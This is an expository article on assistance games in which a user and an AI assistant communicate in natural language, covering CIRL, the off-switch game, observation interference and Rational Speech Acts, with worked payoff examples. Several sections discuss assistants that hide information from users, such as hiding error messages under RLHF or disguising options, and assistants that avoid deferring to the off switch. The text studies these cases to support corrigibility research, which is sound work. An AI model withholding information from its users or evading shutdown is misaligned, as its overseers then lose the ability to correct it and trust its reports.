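# Assistance games in which the user and the AI assistant communicate in natural language

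## Assistance games, and what changes when the user can talk

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a user and an AI assistant working towards a goal that only the user knows. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the user can see. The assistant therefore has to work out what the user wants and start helping before it is sure. Researchers in robotics and AI safety study the model because it describes a machine that serves someone's wishes without anyone first writing them down as a formula.

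In early assistance games, the user could only act, such as by steering a robot around a grid, opening a folder or making a paperclip. The user of a language-model assistant can say anything, and the assistant learns about the user's wishes mostly from text. The definitions carry over to this setting almost unchanged, but several of the assumptions that made them easy to work with no longer hold.

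### The pieces of the game

Suppose a user wants to make either soup or salad for supper. The user moves first, and either chops carrots, which go into both dishes, or peels potatoes, which go only into the soup. A kitchen robot watches and then either puts stock on to boil or mixes a salad dressing. Preparing a vegetable that goes into the dish the user wants earns 1 point, the right help from the robot for that dish earns 2, and everything else earns nothing. Both players know from past evenings that soup is three times as likely as salad.

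| Piece | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | $S$ | what is on the counter and the stove |
| The user's actions | $\mathcal{A}_U$ | chop carrots, peel potatoes |
| The assistant's actions | $\mathcal{A}_A$ | boil stock, set out the salad things |
| Transition rule | $T$ | how each action changes the kitchen |
| Possible intents | $\Theta$ | soup, salad |
| Shared reward | $R(s, a_U, a_A; \theta)$ | 1 point for useful vegetables, 2 for the right help |
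| Prior | $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | soup 3/4, salad 1/4 |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$, from 0 to 1 | 1, so that later points count in full |

The starting state and the user's intent θ are drawn from the prior, and only the user sees θ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the user's policy may take θ as an input. The assistant's policy is a function of the history of states and actions, so θ can affect its behaviour only through what the user has done. The assistant needs this history as well as the present state because, as Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, any earlier action may be evidence about the goal. For example, a user who opens the cupboard with the soup pot in it and closes it again leaves the kitchen exactly as it was, but a robot that remembers this has evidence about what the user wants.

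A pair of policies has one score, the joint expected return:

$$J(\pi_U, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_U^t, a_A^t; \theta)\right]$$

The expectation averages over the draw of θ, chance in the world and any randomness in the two policies. An assistant that serves soup eaters perfectly but salad eaters badly fails on a quarter of the evenings. The reward inside the sum measures what the user really wants, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on what raters approve of.

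### Where the model came from

Fern and colleagues called their version a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of one agent making a series of decisions in a world whose state it can see. Their version adds a user's goal that the assistant cannot see, such as the dish the user means to cook or the folder they are looking for. An earlier conference version used the term "assistant POMDP". Fern and colleagues modeled the user as a fixed policy that is part of the environment and "need not be optimal in any sense". In two game-like environments with human subjects, the resulting assistants substantially reduced the work people had to do.

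Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), made the user a second player. CIRL is the assistance game in which both players see the whole state and each other's actions, so only θ is hidden. They wanted to fix an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone behave, assumes the behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and infers the reward function behind it.

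Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to align a machine with a person. The first is that the robot adopts the person's desires as its own, so a robot that watches people in the morning will learn to want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the permanent objective of earning reward for the person. The second is that the robot learns only by watching, and someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if alone, teaches it poorly. Much of what they list as missing involves talking, such as the person explaining the steps or the robot asking what the button with the steam symbol is for. Their worked examples nevertheless use only physical actions.

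One of these examples proves that it can be a mistake for a user to demonstrate a task as if working alone, even when the assistant learning from the demonstration assumes the user will do so. In the example, a user and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The user first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

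A user with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to this user and a mixed pair is worth 1, so a user who ignores the assistant makes two staples. The assistant then infers only that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this user. After a mixed pair, it would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The mixed pair therefore loses 0.02 in the demonstration but gains 4.1 afterwards. Over both rounds, demonstrating two staples yields 92(1 − θ) and demonstrating a mixed pair yields 51. By symmetry with paperclips, the mixed pair is better for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a user who ignores the assistant would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

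Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The learner estimated the reward more accurately, and had less regret, after demonstrations computed to teach than after expert demonstrations. An algorithm played the user, so the experiment is evidence about what a good teacher would do but only weak evidence about what people do. The user has an incentive to teach because both players share the reward, even though the game doesn't instruct the user to do so.

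### Best responses, optimal pairs and POMDPs

A best response is a policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is fixed. An optimal policy pair is one that maximises J, the reward the two policies earn together. In an optimal pair, each policy is a best response to the other. But two policies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair, as the kitchen example shows.

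Let the user act as if alone. A user who wants salad always chops carrots. For a user who wants soup the two vegetables are equally good, so suppose they pick each half the time. When the robot sees carrots, the probability of salad rises from 1/4 to

$$\frac{\tfrac14 \cdot 1}{\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12} = 0.4$$

which still favours soup. The robot's best response is to boil stock whatever it sees, for an expected total of 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 2.5. Against a robot that always boils stock the user cannot do any better either, so both are best-responding and every salad evening goes wrong. Now let users who want soup always peel potatoes. This costs them nothing, carrots come to mean salad, and the pair scores the full 3.

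In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) call the limit in the solitary case an inference ceiling. In their block-building game, which has the same structure, a robot that initially assigns more than two-thirds probability to the wrong shape will finish that shape whatever the user does. Making the user more rational does not help, because the user already chooses perfectly for someone working alone.

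The better pair requires an understanding between the players, which the definition of an optimal pair assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an optimal pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the user learns θ, and they concede that programming both players is infeasible in practice. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player may see only part of the world. It adds that one game can have several optimal pairs with different ways of communicating, so an assistant that has learned its half of one pair may meet a user who is following a different pair.

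A more modest approach, and a more common one in work on practical assistants, is to fix a user model and look for the best response to it. A user model is an assumption about what a user with each possible intent would do or say. Fixing one turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem for a single agent in which part of the state is hidden. The user's behaviour becomes part of how the world reacts, θ becomes the hidden part of the state, and the user's actions become clues to θ. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, credits this equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) relies on it for language-model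 assistants.

In the POMDP the assistant keeps a belief, a probability distribution b over the possible intents, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each thing the user does:

$$b_{t}(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\, \pi_U(a_U^t \mid s_{t-1}, \theta)$$

Everything the assistant learns about θ from the user depends on the user model $\pi_U$. If the model is wrong, the assistant ends up with a best response to a policy that the user does not follow.

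Finding an optimal pair of policies also reduces to a POMDP, but a different one, in which an imaginary coordinator gives both players their policies. It has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, although Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that its set of actions is exponential in the number of intents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this reduction to show that, in some optimal pair, the assistant's policy depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, and the user's policy depends on those and θ. Laidlaw and colleagues cite that result for a simpler user policy that depends only on the state and θ. This leaves out the assistant's belief, but a user who can tell that the robot has guessed soup has reason to behave differently from one who cannot. The simplification does less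 harm in conversation if the state includes the transcript, as it does for Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, because the transcript holds most of the evidence behind the assistant's belief.

### The noisily rational user

Real users make mistakes, and a user model that rules mistakes out will break at the first one. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann user, also called noisily rational, who takes better actions more often but not always:

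$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta))}$$

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the user expects after taking action a in state s. The number β measures how reliably the user picks well. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the user takes only the best actions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify this formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Among all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within some margin of the best, it has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond that margin. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

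In the kitchen example, a user who wants salad and counts only their own point chops carrots 73% of the time when β = 1. Seeing the user chop carrots then raises the robot's probability of salad from 25% to 33%, and seeing them chop potatoes lowers it to 15%. With β = 5, carrots raise it to just under 40%, close to the ceiling, and potatoes lower it to 0.4%. So a robot that overestimates β will be almost certain that the user wants soup after they chop potatoes once by mistake. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports more generally that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference. In the navigation task of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a user who was trying to teach did best when the learner expected an intermediate amount of noise.

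### What open-ended language changes

When the user can talk, the formal game adds messages to the actions available to each player. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for instance, split the state into the outside world and the conversation so far, and the actions into external actions and messages. The user in the kitchen can now say "salad tonight", and this solves the earlier problem with the carrots. The formulas above still apply, but four features of the game change.

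The set of possible messages is very large. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant for business quotes whose language model has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens (words or pieces of words). English customer messages average about 24 tokens, which allows around 10<sup>129</sup> strings of that length. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a designer could list. By comparison, the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, large for the field, has a little over 20,000 possible actions. The size of the set matters for the Boltzmann formula because its denominator sums over everything the user could have said. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody can observe the set of options, the modeller may get it wrong and infer the wrong reward. The number of policies also becomes much larger. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan,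 Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to count policies in one-round games, by which the kitchen example has 16 pairs of deterministic policies. With a thousand sentences in place of the two vegetables, the robot alone would have 2<sup>1000</sup> policies to choose from.

Messages also usually have no direct effect on reward. Chopping carrots improves supper directly, while saying "salad" has no effect until somebody acts on it. This mostly helps the user. In games without a common language, each action has to earn reward and carry information at once, a tension that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe and that speech removes. (Speech still takes effort, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a penalty for reading questions and writing answers.) But inverse reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward to infer intent. A Boltzmann user who ignores the assistant gets the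 same reward from every sentence, so every sentence is equally probable under every intent, and the assistant's belief never changes. A user model for speech therefore has to connect the words to what the assistant might do in response. Jeon and colleagues do this with a grounding function, which maps a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" to the robot behaviours that fit it. The average reward of those behaviours then replaces Q in the Boltzmann formula.

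The meaning of a message depends on convention and context rather than on a code the two players agreed on. A user who says "soup" for salad and "salad" for soup scores as well on J as anyone else, as long as the robot knows. With n available messages and two intents, there are n(n − 1) such codes, all equally good. Emmons and colleagues caution that a theoretical solution may require the user to send information through an "unnatural communication convention". People already have a language, which mostly settles the choice of code in advance, whereas the players in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' work have to learn to understand each other over many rounds.

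English was not designed for this kitchen task, however, so a request can leave the user's goal unclear. "Could you get the big bowl out?" fits a large soup as well as a large salad, and a robot that has never worked with the user can't tell what "the usual" means. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) separates the conventional meaning of an utterance from what a listener can infer from the speaker's choice to say it. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and Ho, 2022) observes that what people say ranges from concrete instructions to abstract descriptions of the world, and that machine-learning methods have difficulty drawing the right inferences from such varied input.

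Finally, users can state their goals in words. Laidlaw and colleagues count around ten or fewer possible values of θ in the small games that came before theirs. A talking user can state a goal that is on no such list, such as a warm salad without nuts because a guest is allergic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore write θ in natural language. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user hold a changing set of goals that no designer fixed beforehand. For example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and rules out dairy when asked about other considerations. Users can also describe things that are not present. In an example from Sumers and colleagues, an experienced forager describes poisonous mushrooms to a learner who has never come across one.

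This freedom makes the prior and the reward in the original definition hard to supply. The prior was a distribution over a known list, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that a trustworthy prior over intents in natural language may not be available. The reward was a formula, but now something has to judge whether the bowl on the table counts as a warm salad without nuts, and they use a language model for this. When the shopper adds the ban on dairy, it is also unclear whether the question uncovered a wish or created one. CIRL allows only the first possibility, because θ is fixed and the user knows it from the start. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* drops the assumption that the user already knows the rewards. The person learns them by trying things, and the robot sees the choices but not how they turned out.

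## What a message channel adds to the game

In CIRL, the user's intent is the only thing either player has to learn from the other. But an assistant built on a language model usually knows things the user doesn't, because it has read files, run code or searched the web for the user. Messages from either player can therefore help the other, and which player can send them affects who makes the decisions.

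### Writing messages into the definition

Emmons and colleagues start from a game in which each player has only a partial view of the world. At each step the user receives an observation from a set $\Omega_U$ and the assistant receives one from a set $\Omega_A$. Each player's policy can depend only on what that player has seen and done. To let the user talk, they choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of messages and enlarge two pieces of the game:

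$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}_U = \mathcal{A}_U \times \mathcal{M}, \qquad \hat{\Omega}_A = \Omega_A \times \mathcal{M}$$

At every step, the user now picks a message as well as an ordinary action, and the assistant receives that message unaltered along with its ordinary observation. The transition rule and the reward don't depend on the message. Making the same change with the players' roles swapped gives the assistant a channel to the user, and making both changes gives a two-way channel.

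The set $\mathcal{M}$ also has to contain a different message for each thing the sender might have observed, so that they can report everything they privately know. Suppose the user in the kitchen knows which of two dishes they want and which of three ingredients have gone off. If we count the intent as part of what the user observes, there are 2 × 2³ = 16 possible reports, so 16 messages are enough. Emmons and colleagues call such a channel unbounded, even though a finite game needs only finitely many messages.

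Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and bind nobody. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the assistance game as a signalling game, in which an informed sender (the user) sends a signal to a receiver (the assistant), who then acts. Unlike the receiver in other signalling games, the assistant is trying to maximise the sender's reward. Neither player therefore gains by misleading the other, whereas someone buying a used car has reason to doubt the seller's description.

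The *conversational assistance game* of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues is closer to a chat window. Both players can see the whole conversation so far, and they take turns, starting with the user. There are six types of message: user requests, assistant questions, user answers, verbal actions (such as a recipe that the assistant writes out), user corrections, and messages that end the conversation. The reward has two parts:

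$$R = G(s_t, \theta) - C(a_U^t, a_A^t)$$

G is the reward for the result, and it arrives only when the conversation ends. C is the cost of the exchange to the user, including that of receiving the wrong help. The user can set C, and the assistant knows its value. Messages in this game are therefore not "cheap talk" in the economists' sense, and a question is worth asking only if the answer raises G by more than the exchange adds to C.

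The definition also covers who may end the conversation. In one version, the conversation ends when the assistant first attempts the task, so the assistant can learn more only by asking questions beforehand. In the other, the user decides whether to accept the attempt or correct it, so the assistant can learn from the user's reaction as it would from an answer to a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier work on clarifying questions generally considered only the first version.

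They also assume that the user opens with a request, answers when asked, and leaves all physical actions to the assistant. In the original kitchen example the user could signal by chopping carrots, but here the assistant learns what the user wants only from their words. Apart from θ, both players see everything in this game, so the results below about assistants with private information need the more general construction of Emmons and colleagues.

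### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to calculate the exact value of a message. It builds on the off-switch game, a 2017 model in which an assistant considering one action can take it, shut itself off, or wait for the user to allow or forbid it. In the original model, the user knows everything the assistant knows, so an assistant unsure whether the action is good does best to wait. In the 2024 version, each player has some information that the other lacks.

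In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files from a computer that runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant has some code for the job, which is either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it earns nothing:

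| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is for a crash. Legacy code on version 2.0 just fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always waits for the user's decision, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. The user then has to go by the average of each row, which is −1 for version 1.0 and +2 for version 2.0. So the user forbids the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, and the pair earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

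The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. The user behaves as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best play without messages. They describe the waiting as implicit communication, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the wait that the code is modern.

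If the user sends one bit stating the version before the assistant acts, the assistant runs the code only when it matches that version, and the pair earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2. No policy can do better, since the code runs in exactly the two cases where it helps. The message is therefore worth 1/4 of a point.

A one-bit message from the assistant works just as well. If the assistant says which kind of code it has and then waits, the user can allow exactly the matching cases, and the pair again earns 2. The user then makes every decision, whereas the assistant makes them all when the user sends the bit.

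### Who decides when the players can talk

Garber and colleagues prove general versions of both observations. In their model, each player sees their own information, both players send one message each at the same time, and then they act. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the same order of steps in its definition of the cheap talk extension of a game.

Giving either player or both a richer set of messages never lowers the optimal payoff, because the players can always ignore the new messages and play as they did before.

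The second result is that if the user can report everything they have observed, some optimal pair has the assistant never waiting, and if the assistant can do so, some optimal pair has it always waiting. In either case, the player who receives the report knows everything the two of them know and can decide alone at no loss.

This might suggest that giving the assistant more to say will lead it to defer more. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen when the channel is still too small for a full report. Their own example has a flaw, because a pair in which the assistant always waits ties with the pair they identify as optimal. Changing three of the payoffs breaks the tie and saves the result. Here is a version with that change, in which the assistant has one of three scripts, the user has one of four machines, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

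| | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Machine 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Machine 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Machine 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the assistant's best choice is to wait, whichever script it has. The user then allows the script only on machine 4, since each of the other three rows adds up to a loss, and the pair earns 30/12 = 2.5. If the assistant ran script C instead of waiting, the pair would earn only 29/12, because C loses one point overall on the other three machines.

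With two messages, the assistant can tell the user whether it has script A or B. The user then allows A on machines 1 and 4 and B on machines 2 and 4, and each script contributes 15 points. This leaves no message for C. If the assistant also used B's message for C, the user would allow C on machines 2 and 4, which would contribute 8 points. Running C without asking contributes 9, so the assistant no longer waits when it has C. The best pair therefore earns (15 + 15 + 9)/12 = 3.25.

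With three messages, the assistant can name any script. It always waits again, the user allows C on machines 3 and 4, and the pair earns 43/12, about 3.58. The payoff rises with each added message, but the share of cases in which the assistant waits falls from all to two-thirds, then returns to all. The two-thirds share can be made arbitrarily close to zero by making script C common enough and scaling the payoffs to match.

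The user's messages can have a similarly unexpected effect. In another example from Garber and colleagues, a single bit from the user makes the assistant wait more often and raises the payoff from 1 to 1.3, even though an assistant that hears everything never needs to wait. Without that bit, the assistant shuts itself off in some situations because the user, who can't tell which situation the assistant is in, might approve something disastrous. The bit rules out the disastrous cases, so the assistant can safely ask.

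Garber and colleagues argue that how often the assistant defers matters even when the payoff is rising, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the user cares about. If it does, an assistant that maximises it by avoiding the off switch is a concern. A designer who wants deference can't rely on better communication to produce it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi builds it in by ranking deference to the user strictly above the reward for the task. In the File Deletion Game, this ranking would lower the payoff by 3/4 of a point without messages, but would not lower it if the assistant can say which kind of code it has.

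### Hiding things in order to communicate

Free information never makes the best achievable result worse for a person deciding alone. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the user's goals would ever have reason to withhold information from the user. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another available action would have given the user a more informative observation while having the same effect on the world and the reward. One observation is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second.

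The assistant often has an incentive to reveal information to the user. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The user then chooses whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the user doesn't run it and earns 0. If the assistant first turns logging back on, the user can run the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average rises to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, where earlier work found that a model can have an incentive to hide error messages because this earns it better feedback. They prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering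 actions.

An assistant with private information may have to interfere with what the user sees. In one example, a user asks for a list showing which of ten CUDA versions are available to install. Some versions don't work with the machine's other software, and only the assistant knows which. The user gets a reward of 1 for installing a version that is both available and compatible. The assistant can't speak in this game, but it can remove versions from the list, and its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. With the filtered list, the same user always succeeds, even without knowing that the assistant filtered it.

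Whether the filtering leaves the user less informed depends on what the user knows about the assistant. A user who knows the assistant's policy can infer that the versions on the short list are compatible, which the full list would not reveal. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies instead of single actions and assumes that the user knows the assistant's policy. Under this definition, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference. Emmons and colleagues also avoid the word "deception", because a user who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world.

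Hiding products is a crude way to communicate, as a simulated shopping game shows. Each of five products has two features that add up to its value. The user sees one feature of each product, and the assistant sees the other feature of some of them. The assistant can communicate only by hiding products. Over 30,000 trials, hiding products lowered the payoff when the assistant had no private information, and became more worthwhile as its private information grew. But the user's knowledge about each hidden product went to waste, so hiding too many did harm.

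A message avoids this loss. In the CUDA example, the assistant can leave the list alone and say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that, if the assistant has an unbounded channel to the user, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with observations and the user takes them at face value. In their proof, the assistant reports everything it sees. The user can then work out what the assistant would have hidden and act as they would have on the filtered view.

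In their third example, the user has information that the assistant needs. A user picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later have to pick one on the user's behalf. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is designed for graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPUs come from Intel or AMD. Here both computers are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD, so the user's choice will reveal only the weak preference. The assistant can make one appear to be a GPU machine, and the user's choice will then reveal the strong preference.

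In this example the right brand is worth 1 now and the right type of computer is worth 10 later. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the average payoffs are:

| What the players do | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the true choice and the user picks their favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one computer | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant shows the true choice and the user picks by a secret code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
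| The assistant shows the true choice and the user also states their preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The secret code in the third row might be that choosing the first computer means "I like GPUs". This code makes the disguise unnecessary, but Emmons and colleagues find it implausible because the two players would have to agree on it beforehand and the user would have to ignore which computer they want. With a message, the user can choose the computer they want and say in words whether they like GPUs.

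A channel from the assistant to the user does not solve this problem on its own, because the user has the missing information. Emmons and colleagues prove that in such a game, even if the assistant can send any message, every optimal pair of policies involves either interference or a user who gives up immediate reward to send a signal. With an unbounded channel in both directions, some optimal pair needs neither. In that pair, the user makes straightforward choices and assumes that the assistant is honest, and the assistant hides nothing. This guarantee doesn't extend to users who make mistakes, since a noisily rational user may choose better after reading a short summary than a long manual page.

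### Where real messages fall short

These theorems assume that sending messages takes no time or effort, that the receiver understands them perfectly, and that the players have already agreed what they mean. Emmons and colleagues do not expect this to hold in practice. They note that communication takes the user time and effort and that the two players will "sometimes" fail to understand each other, so they expect interference to remain a concern even when the assistant can send text messages. The File Deletion Game roughly shows how much each assumption matters.

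Stating the version raises the payoff from 7/4 to 2, so a user who states it every time benefits only if sending the message reduces the payoff by less than 1/4. An assistant that asks only when it has legacy code gains more from each answer. Running legacy code without knowing the version earns 1 on average, and running it only on version 1.0 earns 3/2, so the question is worth asking if it reduces the payoff by less than 1/2. REVOIR, the algorithm of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes a comparison of this kind before it asks anything. The same concern motivates the disguised computers. Emmons and colleagues accept that an assistant with one decision to make could ask the user, but they have in mind an assistant with many decisions, where asking each time would be a burden.

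Waiting for approval may also reduce utility, although Garber and colleagues assume it doesn't. They acknowledge that the main results for the original off-switch game depend on this assumption.

Limited time also limits how much the players can say. Emmons and colleagues mention a model that can take in two million tokens at once, or about 16 novels, and no user wants all of that passed on. The channel from the assistant to the user is therefore usually bounded in practice, and when it is bounded, a few more messages can make the assistant defer less. Several short exchanges can sometimes replace the full report that the theorems assume, because the assistant can ask for the one relevant detail. *MT-PingEval* (2026) studies games with a shared goal in which each player has private information and messages have a maximum length, and looks for games that take at least two rounds of exchange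 to solve.

Misunderstanding can do more damage than the cost of sending a message. If the assistant gets the version wrong with probability ε and always acts on what it understood, the expected payoff is 2 − 3.5ε, so an error rate of one in fourteen wipes out the benefit of the message. Most of the loss comes from modern code. The assistant can instead act on the message only when it has legacy code and wait for approval when it has modern code. The expected payoff is then 2 − ε, and the message is useful as long as the error rate is below one in four. So waiting, which is unnecessary when the assistant understands the user perfectly, becomes valuable when it might misunderstand.

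Some users may learn nothing from the assistant's messages. Garber and colleagues consider a user who decides using only their own observations and infers nothing from what the assistant does or says. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant achieves nothing by telling this user which kind of code it has. But if the user tells the assistant the version, the pair still earns 2, because only the assistant has to understand the message. More information can even hurt such a user. In one example, a more precise observation lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, which can't happen under optimal play.

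The last assumption is that the players agree on what the messages mean. The theorem about richer messages concerns the best possible pair of policies, which two players with a channel may never find. Suppose the user names a version at random and the assistant ignores it. Neither can gain by changing their behaviour alone, so they remain at 7/4 even though the channel works. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that cheap talk always allows such equilibria but can be informative when the players' interests are close enough. It also cites experiments in which people reveal more than the theory predicts. A shared language makes babbling even less likely, because it mostly settles in advance what "version 2.0" means.

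Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a user and an assistant who have no shared language and play the same one-round game many times. The assistant sees only the user's actions and the resulting rewards. They give practical learning rules for both players that guarantee, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The user changes policy rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that 63% grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. If the players start with a shared codebook that translates sequences of user actions into assistant policies, the bound falls to about $\sqrt{T}$. By these bounds, cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the codebook and about 100 times as many with it.

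## Working out what a user means from what they chose to say

A shared language determines which situations a sentence is true of, but users often mean something narrower. If a host offers tea, with or without milk, a guest who answers "tea" will probably get it plain. The answer is also true of milky tea, but the host assumes that a guest who wanted milk would have said so. Inferring what a speaker means from their choice of one message over others they could have sent is called pragmatic inference. An assistant can do this with Bayes' rule, just as it learns from a user's actions, as long as its user model covers how people choose their words.

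### Grice's cooperative speaker

The standard account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice observed that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree, so participants expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. He called this the cooperative principle and sorted its more specific rules, the maxims, into four categories. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

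A hearer who assumes that the speaker follows these rules can work out meanings the speaker didn't state, which Grice called conversational implicatures. A guest who asks for "tea" but wants milk in it has given too little information, so a guest who follows the rule of quantity must want it plain. Someone who hears "Could you close the door?" closes it instead of answering "yes", because a question about their abilities would have no purpose.

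The host cannot tell from the maxims how confident to be in an interpretation. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this lack of determinacy among the problems for theories like Grice's, along with the facts that they predict implicatures that do not occur and that speakers often have other goals. An assistance game assumes that the user and assistant share a reward, which removes much of the last problem. Addressing the lack of determinacy requires assigning probabilities to the possible meanings.

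### The Rational Speech Acts model

The Rational Speech Acts model expresses Grice's reasoning as three probability distributions. The version here follows Sumers and colleagues and includes a term for the cost of a message, as in the more general theory in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what words mean. Let ⟦m⟧(θ) be 1 if message m is true of intent θ and 0 if it is false. The literal listener rules out the intents that make the message false and treats the rest as equally likely:

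$$L_0(\theta \mid m) \propto [\![m]\!](\theta)$$

The speaker has an intent in mind and prefers messages that would lead this literal listener to it, minus the cost C(m) of saying them:

$$S_1(m \mid \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\ln L_0(\theta \mid m) - C(m)]\big)$$

This is the Boltzmann user again, except that the logarithm of the listener's belief takes the place of reward. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker:

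$$L_1(\theta \mid m) \propto S_1(m \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

Suppose that plain tea and tea with milk are equally likely, and that the guest can say "tea", which is true of both, or "tea with milk", which is true only of the second. If messages cost nothing, the three steps give:

| | "tea" | "tea with milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability of plain tea | 1/2 | 0 |
| How often a guest who wants it plain says this | 1 | 0 |
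| How often a guest who wants milk says this, β = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| How often a guest who wants milk says this, β = 4 | 1/17 | 16/17 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability of plain tea, β = 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability of plain tea, β = 4 | 17/18, about 0.94 | 0 |

A guest who wants plain tea can truthfully say only "tea". A guest who wants milk can say "tea", which leads the literal listener to the right drink half the time, or "tea with milk", which always does. At β = 1, this guest chooses between them in the ratio 1 to 2, and so says "tea" a third of the time. A guest who wants plain tea is three times as likely to say "tea", so the probability that someone who says it wants plain tea is 3/4. At β = 4 the ratio is 1 to 2<sup>4</sup>, and the listener is nearly sure that "tea" means plain tea.

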